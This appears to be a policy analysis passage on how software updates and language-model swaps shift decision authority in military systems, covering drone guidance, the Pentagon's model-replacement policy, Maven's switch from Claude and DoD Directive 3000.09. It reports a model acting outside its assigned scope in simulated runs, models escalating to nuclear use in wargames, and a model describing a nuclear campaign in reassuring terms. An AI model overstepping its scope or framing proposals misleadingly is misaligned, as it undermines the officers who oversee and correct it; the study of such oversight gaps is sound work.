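Drones used in combat in Ukraine have often needed new hardware as well as software to gain terminal guidance. With this function, software steers the drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot has chosen a target, which matters because jammers near the target cut the radio link. DroneLife (2024) reported that the company Auterion provides terminal guidance through an app for Skynode S, a small flight computer that it already sold. A drone that carries this computer needs only the app. But many Ukrainian drones lack such a computer, and CSIS found that they first need a small computing chip or a digital camera in place of an analogue one. Janes (2026) reported that the 50,000 Shrike drones whose delivery began in July 2026 get their Skynode S units during production in Germany.

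Once the chip is installed, software updates can add significant capabilities. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module called Underdog that clips onto other firms' drones. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), it was first tested on stationary objects, and repeated software updates then enabled it to chase moving ones. Early modules could take control of the drone 400 metres from the target. By the summer of 2025, modules running the fifth version of the software could do so from 2,000 metres. Newer modules may also have had better electronics, so software may not explain the whole gain.

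The pilot's formal authority stayed the same, since the pilot still approved each attack by locking the drone onto something on the screen. But each approval now covered a longer flight. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. In a demonstration for the newspaper, a test pilot took back control just before impact, which he couldn't have done with a jammed radio link. A car or a pedestrian also has far more time to move into the drone's path in 72 seconds than in 14. However, the longer range lets a pilot lock on before the jamming starts, while the picture is still clear.

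Updates can also do much less than this. Kyiv Post reported that the Ukrainian firm Ukrspecsystems improved the images from its reconnaissance cameras without any new equipment. This is a clearer example than Underdog of an update that left the hardware unchanged, but it did not take over any of the operators' decisions.

Manufacturers now advertise much larger changes. Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) announced an upgrade that turns its targeting software for guided weapons into a platform that manages a mission from tasking through execution. Auterion (2025) said that a software upgrade would let compatible drones attack together as a swarm, and that more than 33,000 Skynode units then on their way to Ukraine could receive it. These are sales announcements, and a unit that can receive an upgrade does not necessarily have it. But if Auterion is right, Ukraine had the hardware for a large change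 in what the drones decide before the change itself, and counting drones would not have shown whether it had happened.

### The case for frequent updates

Updating less often would be a mistake for armed forces whose enemy adapts. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told DroneLife that jammers were on "every trench, every tank, every vehicle". Russian forces also use decoys and camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their target-recognition models on recent combat footage. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach and engage their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. That estimate is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to speak well of the technology, and it counts hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even a much smaller gain would matter to soldiers who depend on the drones.

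Delay can also harm civilians. If a model mistakes farm vehicles for military trucks, it will keep making that mistake while the corrected version waits for approval.

Frequent releases also make repair faster. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, through the same channel that had spread it. The withdrawal did not fix computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations to come back online. A slower channel would have allowed more time to catch the fault, but it would also have slowed CrowdStrike's response to new attacks, which was the reason for having a fast channel.

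Small releases are easier to trace. If the acceptance rate jumps the day after a release with only one change, a reviewer knows to check that change first, whereas finding the cause among 200 changes could take weeks. This advantage disappears when reviewers look only at the latest release, because a series of small changes can move a system far from its baseline.

After the failure, CrowdStrike kept its fast channel but began releasing each file to a small group first and then to larger ones, pausing at each stage to watch for trouble. CrowdStrike says customers also gained control over where and when the files arrive. Armed forces could do much the same, but staged release catches only the problems that someone is watching for. CrowdStrike watches for crashes and surges of false alarms. To catch a shift in authority, a programme would have to compare the first unit's approval times and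 rejection rates with the baseline before sending the update to the second unit.

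## Replacing the AI model inside an unchanged system

An engineer who changes a threshold or a timer can usually predict the effect, but a new model may answer every request a little differently, and nobody can work out the differences in advance by reading its files. Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has been to replace models quickly.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a 9 January memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders, Hegseth directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Deployment within 30 days is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models.

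The target concerns what suppliers and networks must be able to do, so a programme that kept an older model for a year would not clearly violate it. But Hegseth also wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and a manager who passes over a newer model will probably have to explain why.

Other parts of the memo remove obstacles to a swap. Programme managers must buy AI systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. The acquisition office had 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth's list of blockers includes authorisations to operate, testing and certification. The board could therefore waive a test that might have caught a change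 in authority, unless the law requires that test. Its decisions do not appear to be public.

The memo also requires the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and future funding is to depend mainly on those two measures. A tool will tend to show less use when officers stop to check every proposal than when they accept proposals without checking them. The measure of mission effect could correct for this if it counts mistakes, but the memo leaves the CDAO to decide what that measure includes.

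Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model does what people intend. For some kinds of work, the case for frequent software updates supports his argument. But 30 days may be long enough to measure average accuracy and still too short to discover behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

### How far the Pentagon has met the target

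The best-documented delivery, ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil, was slow. *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on it in February 2026. In June the company expected to go live by early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). Users got it on 31 August, at least six months after the agreement. Part of the wait may have been due to security testing, which a former defence official cited in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) described as involving the National Security Agency and the agency that runs the military's networks.

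This was a supplier's first deployment, however, and the 30-day target runs from a model's public release. The version inside the military ChatGPT does not seem to have been disclosed, so outsiders can't work out how old it was at launch. Later versions should arrive faster because the accounts, connections and security paperwork already exist. Edwards reported in July that the department is also testing AI agents that do some of the paperwork for authorisations to operate. When discussing Maven in September, Michael mentioned "newer versions" of ChatGPT without identifying them. There appears to be no official figure for how often the Pentagon has met its target.

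GenAI.mil also lets users switch models themselves. A defence official quoted by Military Times recommended Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text. Two officers drafting parts of the same plan may use different models, and either may switch from one day to the next. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends the platform's models for combat, but people use the platform for planning and logistics. The Navy told its commands to move to it by 30 April. A baseline for an office that uses GenAI.mil needs to record which model people chose for each task, because the platform's name and version number won't show this.

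### What a more capable model does with the same permissions

Suppose a planning officer asks a model to work out how to supply a brigade for a week, a job that would take a member of her staff five hours. The old model can reliably do only about an hour's worth of that work at a time, so she splits the job into five parts and reviews each result before starting the next. The new model can do the whole job at once. No permissions have changed and she still approves the plan, but she now reviews the work once instead of five times. The model has already made choices that she used to see, and sometimes make, along the way, such as which road to use and which unit to supply first.

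In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. This horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%, but even with the full reduction the newer model's horizon is more than four times as long.

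These figures come from software tasks and may not apply to staff work. The models also fail in half of their attempts at tasks of that length. A programmer can often find the failures by running the code, but an officer may not discover that a supply plan is flawed until it is under way.

The closest military example is the drafting of an exercise order, the full set of instructions for a large exercise. According to Military Times, the Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce one in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The department was promoting its own platform, and the comparison is between working with AI and working without it, rather than between two models. The example still suggests that many small drafting decisions can shift from people to a model once it can handle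 long tasks.

A new model may also use permissions that the old one had but could not exploit. If the building tool is allowed to search 12 databases but the old model writes faulty queries for ten of them, its proposals draw on only two. If a new model queries all 12 correctly, the proposals can draw on ten more databases with no change to the permissions list. The baseline should therefore record which tools the software actually calls, and how often, as well as which ones it is allowed to call.

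The effect of a model swap depends on what the software can reach. The official who could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox also told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Without such connections, even a much better model can do little more than write. A more capable model that has them may act on things nobody assigned to it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

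### Refusals and contract terms

When a model refuses a request, the case goes back to a person. If one model refuses 40 requests in 1,000 and its replacement refuses none, the software drafts answers to the 40 that staff used to handle. Those 40 are probably among the most sensitive, since sensitivity is the usual reason for a refusal.

Few public figures show how often AI models refuse military questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) provides some, having tested seven models on a large set of foreign-policy problems. In problems about using force, the highest refusal rate was just over 4%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when advising Russia. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused occasionally. For the four open-weight models, the researchers had to use a technique that made the software pick the most likely of the listed answers, which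 left those models no obvious way to decline. A military programme that runs its own copy of an open-weight model could do the same, so swapping a company's hosted model for an open-weight one can remove refusals even if the new model would refuse just as often when writing freely.

A supplier's contract can also forbid tasks that its model would carry out if asked. In November 2026 Michael complained on television that Anthropic's terms had ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Replacing such a supplier with one that accepts any lawful use widens formal authority, because it changes what the rules permit. A reviewer can ask to see the new contract. OpenAI's terms may also set limits. When the company announced its agreement for classified networks in March, it claimed to have kept three "red lines"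 on how the military may use its systems, as Edwards reported.

### Different models in the same crises

The most studied difference between models is how readily they recommend force. Interest in this grew after Rivera and colleagues had models play wargames in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models in that study were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and the researchers could find no predictable pattern in its timing. Rivera and colleagues also noted how much the outcome varied with the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Those models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly because it raised the question.

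Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, wanted a test that developers could repeat whenever a new model came out. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 of them about escalation. Each describes a dispute between two states and offers two or three possible responses. The team turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions by substituting different countries. They ran the three companies' hosted models five times each in December 2024 and averaged the results.

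The models differed significantly only on escalation. Their differences on cooperation, intervention and alliances were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to avoid force, while Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B chose it most. When the scenarios offered three options, Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a rate 26% higher than the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so models from the same family are not always interchangeable. The building tool in the earlier example falls back to a smaller model whenever its server is slow, and a developer might well pick one from the same family.

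The number of options also changed the ranking. With two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force, and did so more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain. It mostly chose to threaten force when that was offered as a third option. A model could therefore pass a test that uses one question format but behave differently in a fielded system that uses another.

The scenarios have no correct answers and some disputes call for force, so a model that recommends force more often isn't necessarily giving worse advice. Jensen and colleagues also cite work in which AI did not push a wargame towards escalation. Their own result supports the narrower conclusion that changing the model can change the recommendation even when the question stays the same.

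Payne (2026), of King's College London, studied longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

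| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row is misleading on its own because it counts accidents as well as deliberate choices. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a less severe choice into all-out war. Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which the model chose all-out war. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

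GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and lost every match against the other models, but with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Anyone who compared Claude with GPT-5.2 only on open-ended crises would have concluded that switching to GPT-5.2 reduces the danger. Payne warns that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But targeting staff nearly always work to deadlines, so a test without deadlines would be a poor guide to how a model would behave in their work.

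It isn't clear how well one version's behavior predicts the next version's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least forceful models in the 2025 benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic attack more often than its rivals in Payne's games, but the tests were too different to show that Claude had changed. Payne sees some continuity within each company's models, because their styles in the nuclear games resembled those he had found in an earlier study, where older versions played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Neither study compared two versions of the same model on the same crises, which is the comparison needed to assess a routine upgrade.

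In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "controlled but decisive", with strikes "strictly limited" to military targets. A commander who read only that description might think the campaign was milder than it was. If a new model describes the same proposal in more reassuring terms than the old model did, officers may approve it more readily.

There is little direct evidence that a swap has this effect on military users. Michael's remark that Maven users prefer ChatGPT to Claude only describes what they like. But in March, military users and contractors had told reporters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. People who like a model probably check it less, as Aghion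 and Tirole's principal does with an agent she trusts, but neither account includes data on how much users checked. A programme could measure this by showing officers the same wrong proposal in each model's prose and counting how many reject each version.

### What the simulations leave open

A new model can recommend force more often without settling a larger share of cases. Suppose a tool advises on 1,000 incidents a day, and officers form their own view on 200 of them and accept the advice on the other 800. If the old model recommends force in 10% of those 800 incidents and the new one in 30%, the number of forceful actions that nobody independently judged rises from 80 to 240 a day. The tool's effective authority, the share of cases it settles, is 0.80 with either model, so a reviewer who tracks only that figure would miss the increase.

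Officers may instead notice that a new model is too aggressive and start checking it more, which would reduce its effective authority. Neither the benchmark nor the nuclear games included a human reviewer, so they can't show which of these happens.

They also differ greatly from Maven in other ways. Both studies used public versions of the models, with prompts the researchers wrote. Forces use versions that suppliers have adapted for government, inside software that narrows the task. A model may behave quite differently when playing a head of state than when summarising drone footage. METR's figures come from software work, and the UK institute's come from simulated runs. This evidence gives reasons to expect that a model swap could change how much a military system decides, and it identifies behaviour worth measuring before and after a swap. It does not show that this has happened in any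 fielded system.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The replacement of Claude in 2026 is the largest military model swap on public record. In February, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, which cited Axios.

Both sides describe the dispute as one over limits on use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and officials argued that a private company should have no say in how the military lawfully uses a tool it has bought. Anthropic would not give up its two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but promised to help with a smooth handover if the Pentagon dropped the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, court-released emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also show the two arguing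 about guardrails, not access.

The accounts differ on how much the restrictions covered. Michael's November list, which included battlefield management and weapons development, is much broader than the two limits Anthropic defended in public. The terms may have contained restrictions beyond the two in dispute, or Michael may have been describing what he thought those two would block in practice.

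The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws, and the company challenged both decisions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one as a violation of free speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that the company's safety restrictions could compromise military operations, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account that draws on Reuters.

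On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor, and that the Pentagon had acted without following any procedure first. It also maintains that the decision punishes it for its public statements on AI safety.

The Pentagon's case in court depended on Claude's built-in restrictions making a real difference to what forces can do, yet Palantir's technology chief publicly claims that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Both can be true if the restrictions would have mattered only in rare cases, or if "impact" means an interruption of service. If Maven's users like the new models better and wait less for answers, as Michael claims, they will probably use them differently, so a swap with "no operational impact" could still change how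 people make decisions.

### What replaced Claude, and what testing is public

Maven now offers a choice of several companies' models in place of Claude. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

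Maven's move was faster than people in the industry had expected. By Michael's account, it happened "months" before September, which means well under six months after the formal designation on 3 March. In March one contractor told Military Times that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a system that replaces an existing one takes 12 to 18 months.

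One possible explanation is that Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, which takes longer than changing one part. Other suppliers were already working towards approval on classified networks, so some of the security testing may have begun before the order. The Pentagon may also have shortened or waived steps. The January memo gave the Barrier Removal Board that power, but nothing public shows that the board used it for Maven.

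There is also no public account of a test that compared the new models with Claude on Maven's own tasks. The closest is the security testing on GenAI.mil, which concerns a different platform and a different question. Such tests may still have taken place, because Palantir had commercial reasons to compare outputs before it switched, and results from a classified targeting system would normally stay secret. But the only public evidence that the swap went well comes from statements by Michael and Palantir's Sankar, who both had an interest in its success.

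In some offices, the change at first reduced what software decided. An official told Military Times in March that staff had gone back to using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the searches of large datasets that Claude had done. Other users delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. For some months, then, different people were probably doing the same job with Claude, another model or a spreadsheet. A reviewer who took a 2026 "before" figure from the spreadsheet period would overstate how much authority the new model gained.

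Prompts and code that Claude wrote may also have stayed in Maven after the model was removed. Two people familiar with Maven told Military Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had produced many of its prompts and workflows. Palantir may have rewritten all of this material or kept what worked. If it kept the old prompts, the new models are following instructions that developers had tuned to a different model. If it rewrote them, the model and its instructions changed together, and nobody can tell which change caused a difference in the output without testing each separately.

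### The position in December 2026

The exclusion was still in force in December. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was undecided in late October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, and no later ruling has come to light. Stan (2026) reported on 19 October, in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, that Michael had ruled out the company's return to the Pentagon. Civilian agencies, however, have moved closer to Anthropic. The company signed a government-wide discount agreement on 27 October and claims that weekly use of its government product has grown about eightfold since February.

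It is less certain that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude altogether. When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the department was using it at all, Freedom Bunker quotes him as replying, "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply-chain work or the uses that Anthropic refuses. His answer was narrower than the spokesperson's statement in October. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have been leaving room for cyber defence, since in May he had called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

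A reviewer would need to know which model versions now run in Maven, when each part of it switched, how many prompts Palantir rewrote, and whether officers approve proposals faster or reject fewer of them than they did with Claude. This information is not public, but Palantir and the Pentagon could probably find most of it in their logs. Comparing the new models directly with Claude would be harder now. If Claude really is gone from the classified networks, nobody there can run it on new cases, so any test the programme skipped before the switch would have to rely on whatever old outputs it saved.

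## Deciding whether a change needs a fresh review

Once a reviewer knows a system has changed, someone has to decide whether the existing approval still covers it. If that person treats the change as minor, the officials who could refuse it may never hear of it. For US weapons, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a software change alone can send a weapon back to the Pentagon's top officials for review, but the directive doesn't normally cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

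### What triggers a senior review

The directive's strictest step is *senior review*. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They verify, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, and the government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term.

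A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the countermeasures it is likely to face "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, and the difference puts the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

That list includes algorithms, so US policy covers software as well as hardware. Each new version is also compared with the weapon that officials approved, not with the last release. If the approved weapon attacks five types of vehicle and each of ten updates adds one more, the final version attacks 15, three times as many as officials approved. The rule should catch this gradual expansion, provided somebody keeps a record of the approved version as the baseline.

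The directive does not define "substantially", and a lot depends on how the officials worded their approval. An approval of attacks on "armoured vehicles" may cover all ten additions, while one that named the five types may not cover even the first.

The five triggers do not include changes in the operator's working conditions. Suppose one operator supervises four munitions and can stop any of them, and a new screen lets her supervise 40. She has a tenth of the time for each, but the missions, environments, targets and countermeasures are the same. A programme could argue that the algorithms are also the same, since only the display changed. The officials check the interface and the training before fielding, but a later change to either does not by itself require a new review.

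The two-stage review also fits poorly with fast updates. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which a two-week software change may not have. The approval before fielding is easier to apply, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it.

### Exemptions and exclusions

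Four kinds of weapon system do not need senior review. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Exempt weapon system | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon | A missile that homes in on the tank its gunner chose |
| Defence of staffed bases, or of vehicles and ships with people aboard | An operator supervises; the targets are objects, not people; the attack is time-critical or too large to handle one by one | A gun that shoots down drones approaching a base |
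| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises; the targets are objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | The targets are objects | A jammer that disables a drone's radio |

These weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and legal review. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", the exclusion that matters most for decision-support software.

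A flow chart in the directive helps programmes apply these rules. It starts when somebody proposes a weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or fielding. The proposal needs senior review unless an earlier approval covers it or one of the exemptions applies. The chart doesn't cover a change that nobody proposes as a modification.

### A new recognition model in an approved autonomous weapon

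An approved munition might circle over a set zone, look for four types of air-defence vehicle and attack any it finds. Suppose its developer replaces the recognition model with one trained on newer footage. The algorithm has changed, so the programme has to judge whether the change is substantial and whether it takes the munition outside its approval. If officials approved any model that meets a stated error rate on those four vehicle types, the new one is probably covered. The case for a new review is stronger if they relied on test results from one model.

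The reason for replacing the model may also affect whether the change needs a fresh review. If the developer retrained the model because the enemy had started using decoys, the expected countermeasures have changed as well. On a strict reading, every retraining against a new decoy could go back to the senior officials. The drafters probably did not intend that, because the same officials must verify before fielding that the programme can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The process therefore allows some reprogramming without a new senior review, but the directive does not specify how much.

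The new model may recognise 30 types of vehicle while the mission file still lists four. The munition's capability has then grown, but its intended targets have not changed. If a unit later adds a fifth type to the file, as in the earlier example of the minivans, that edit could require senior review even if the new model did not.

### An autonomous mode in a semi-autonomous weapon

A drone that attacks only the target its pilot has locked onto is semi-autonomous. Suppose an update adds a mode in which the drone, after losing its radio link, searches the area and attacks any tank it finds. The pilot has then chosen a type of target, not a particular one, so under the directive the drone is clearly an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. It needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

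The same holds if the mode was in the code from the start and a unit switches it on. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a domain such as cyber, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon to operate outside the exemptions without approval. A configuration change in the field can therefore require approval from the Pentagon's top officials.

This provision may have practical use. The July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that some weapons able to work autonomously stay semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is Anduril's Altius drone, which the company marketed as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, however, that the operator still makes the final decision on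 each target. Changing a procedure or a single setting may be enough to move such a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

A drone whose autonomous mode is locked fits the directive's definitions of both an autonomous weapon, which *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon, which is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The exemption and the flow chart are based on the intended use, so the classification depends largely on what the programme declares.

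A smaller update could widen the drone's choice of targets without adding a new mode. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation, and let the weapon find its members. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier but that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the search area could exceed 300 square kilometres. If a developer extended the permitted search time, that area would grow, but the official record would still list the targets as selected by an operator.

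On a gun that defends a staffed base against drone swarms, removing the operator's approval of each shot would be exempt from fresh review if the operator could still intervene. The exemption makes sense because the targets are machines and a person may be too slow to approve every shot. But the software might go from deciding none of the engagements to deciding nearly all of them without a review by the three senior officials.

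### A model swap in a targeting-support tool

The flow chart would not normally apply to replacing the language model in a tool such as Maven, because the tool is not a weapon system. This is true even if officers check far fewer of the new model's proposals than of the old one's.

A lawyer might challenge that classification. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, on which the directive relies, has long defined a weapon system to include equipment related to the weapon, which could arguably cover software that sends targets to particular munitions. But this would not lead to senior review, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising targets that they have selected. The tool would be exempt if a human selects each target. The argument would still be useful to a reviewer, because the directive's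 rules on testing, interfaces and legal review also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

A change of permissions could alter the result much more than a change of model. If the tool gained permission to send an attack order to a munition without an officer's approval, the two together could select and engage a target. Together they would then fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the model had not changed.

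Outside the directive, the rules are weaker. The Pentagon's instruction on software requires benchmarks for AI, but programmes choose their own. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including continued monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, and three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The sample is small and mixes weapons with other tools, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a model swap would be hard to catch in a deployed project that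 nobody monitors.

### Who decides, and who could object

The directive makes the service or agency that owns a weapon responsible for submitting it for senior review. That organisation must therefore first judge whether a change is substantial, and it usually wants the weapon in use quickly.

| Change | Result under the directive | Who makes the judgement | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recognition model in an approved autonomous weapon | Senior review if the change is substantial and outside the approval | The service or agency that owns the weapon | Its lawyers and testers, and the senior officials if they learn of the change |
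| Autonomous mode in a semi-autonomous weapon | Senior review unless another exemption applies | The owner before release, or the combatant commander if a unit enables the mode | The same people |
| Model swap in a targeting-support tool | Normally none | The programme office, which need not make a formal decision about authority | Lawyers, users and the official who authorises the system on the network, each on other grounds |

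An owner that is unsure whether a weapon needs senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The group includes policy, acquisition, legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff officials, but it advises on this question only when asked. The directive contains no procedure for appealing an owner's decision not to submit a weapon.

Documentation requirements are also uneven. Acquisition rules must require a programme to document its conclusion that a weapon falls under one of the four exemptions. The directive does not similarly require a programme to document its conclusion that a change to an approved weapon is too small to need a new review. An inspector could therefore find a signed document explaining why a missile is semi-autonomous, but nothing explaining why a new recognition model in an approved munition was not considered a substantial change. A programme can fill this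 gap by recording its reasons voluntarily.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review, though a law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress. Journalists and the public get little information about these reviews. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

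### The order to revise the directive

The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. No public text of the revision had come to light by December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, in which case the defence committees in Congress should have been told within 30 days. Until a new text appears, outsiders can only apply the 2023 rules and allow for possible changes.

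NSPM-11 says little about what the revision should contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It doesn't say when a modification should require a new review.

Another part of the order, more relevant to model swaps, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This applies to any such system, so it should cover Maven. Agencies would therefore have to prevent a supplier from quietly replacing the model behind its service.

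The safeguard is incomplete because the order doesn't define "materially", and the official who approves a change doesn't have to measure its effect on who makes decisions. It also doesn't cover changes that the Pentagon requests, such as the removal of Claude. The order separately called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. That policy could set rules for decision-support tools, and it may matter more for them than the weapons directive does.

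### Whether the directive should cover command software

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the revised directive treat software as an autonomous weapon system if it commands munitions and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. Ukraine's Delta system already coordinates many kinds of drone, though people still make the engagement decisions. If the directive covers only the munition, it may miss the software that eventually makes those decisions.

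Because the proposed definition depends on what software can do, a programme could no longer keep a locked autonomous mode out of the category by declaring that it didn't intend to use it. But the proposal's scope is unclear. Maven would stay outside the definition as long as an officer has to approve each target. Yet elsewhere, CSIS would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover a tool that only writes target summaries.

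Just Security opposes a wholesale rewrite. It calls on the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents fit among the existing categories. It reasons that a weapon's autonomy depends on how forces choose to use it as well as on what it can do. But it acknowledges that autonomy may eventually lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

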